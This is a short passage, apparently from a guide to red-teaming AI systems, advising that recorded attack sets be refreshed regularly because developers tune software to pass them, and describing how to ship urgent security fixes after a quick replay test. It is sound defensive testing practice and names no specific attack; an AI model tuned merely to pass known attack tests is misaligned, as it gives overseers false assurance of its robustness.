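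Developers will eventually tune their software to pass the recorded attacks, so a red team should add new ones every few months and after any major change to a model or its permissions. When a security fix is urgent, the brigade may have to install it after only the quick replay, keep the old version ready and run the longer test the following week.
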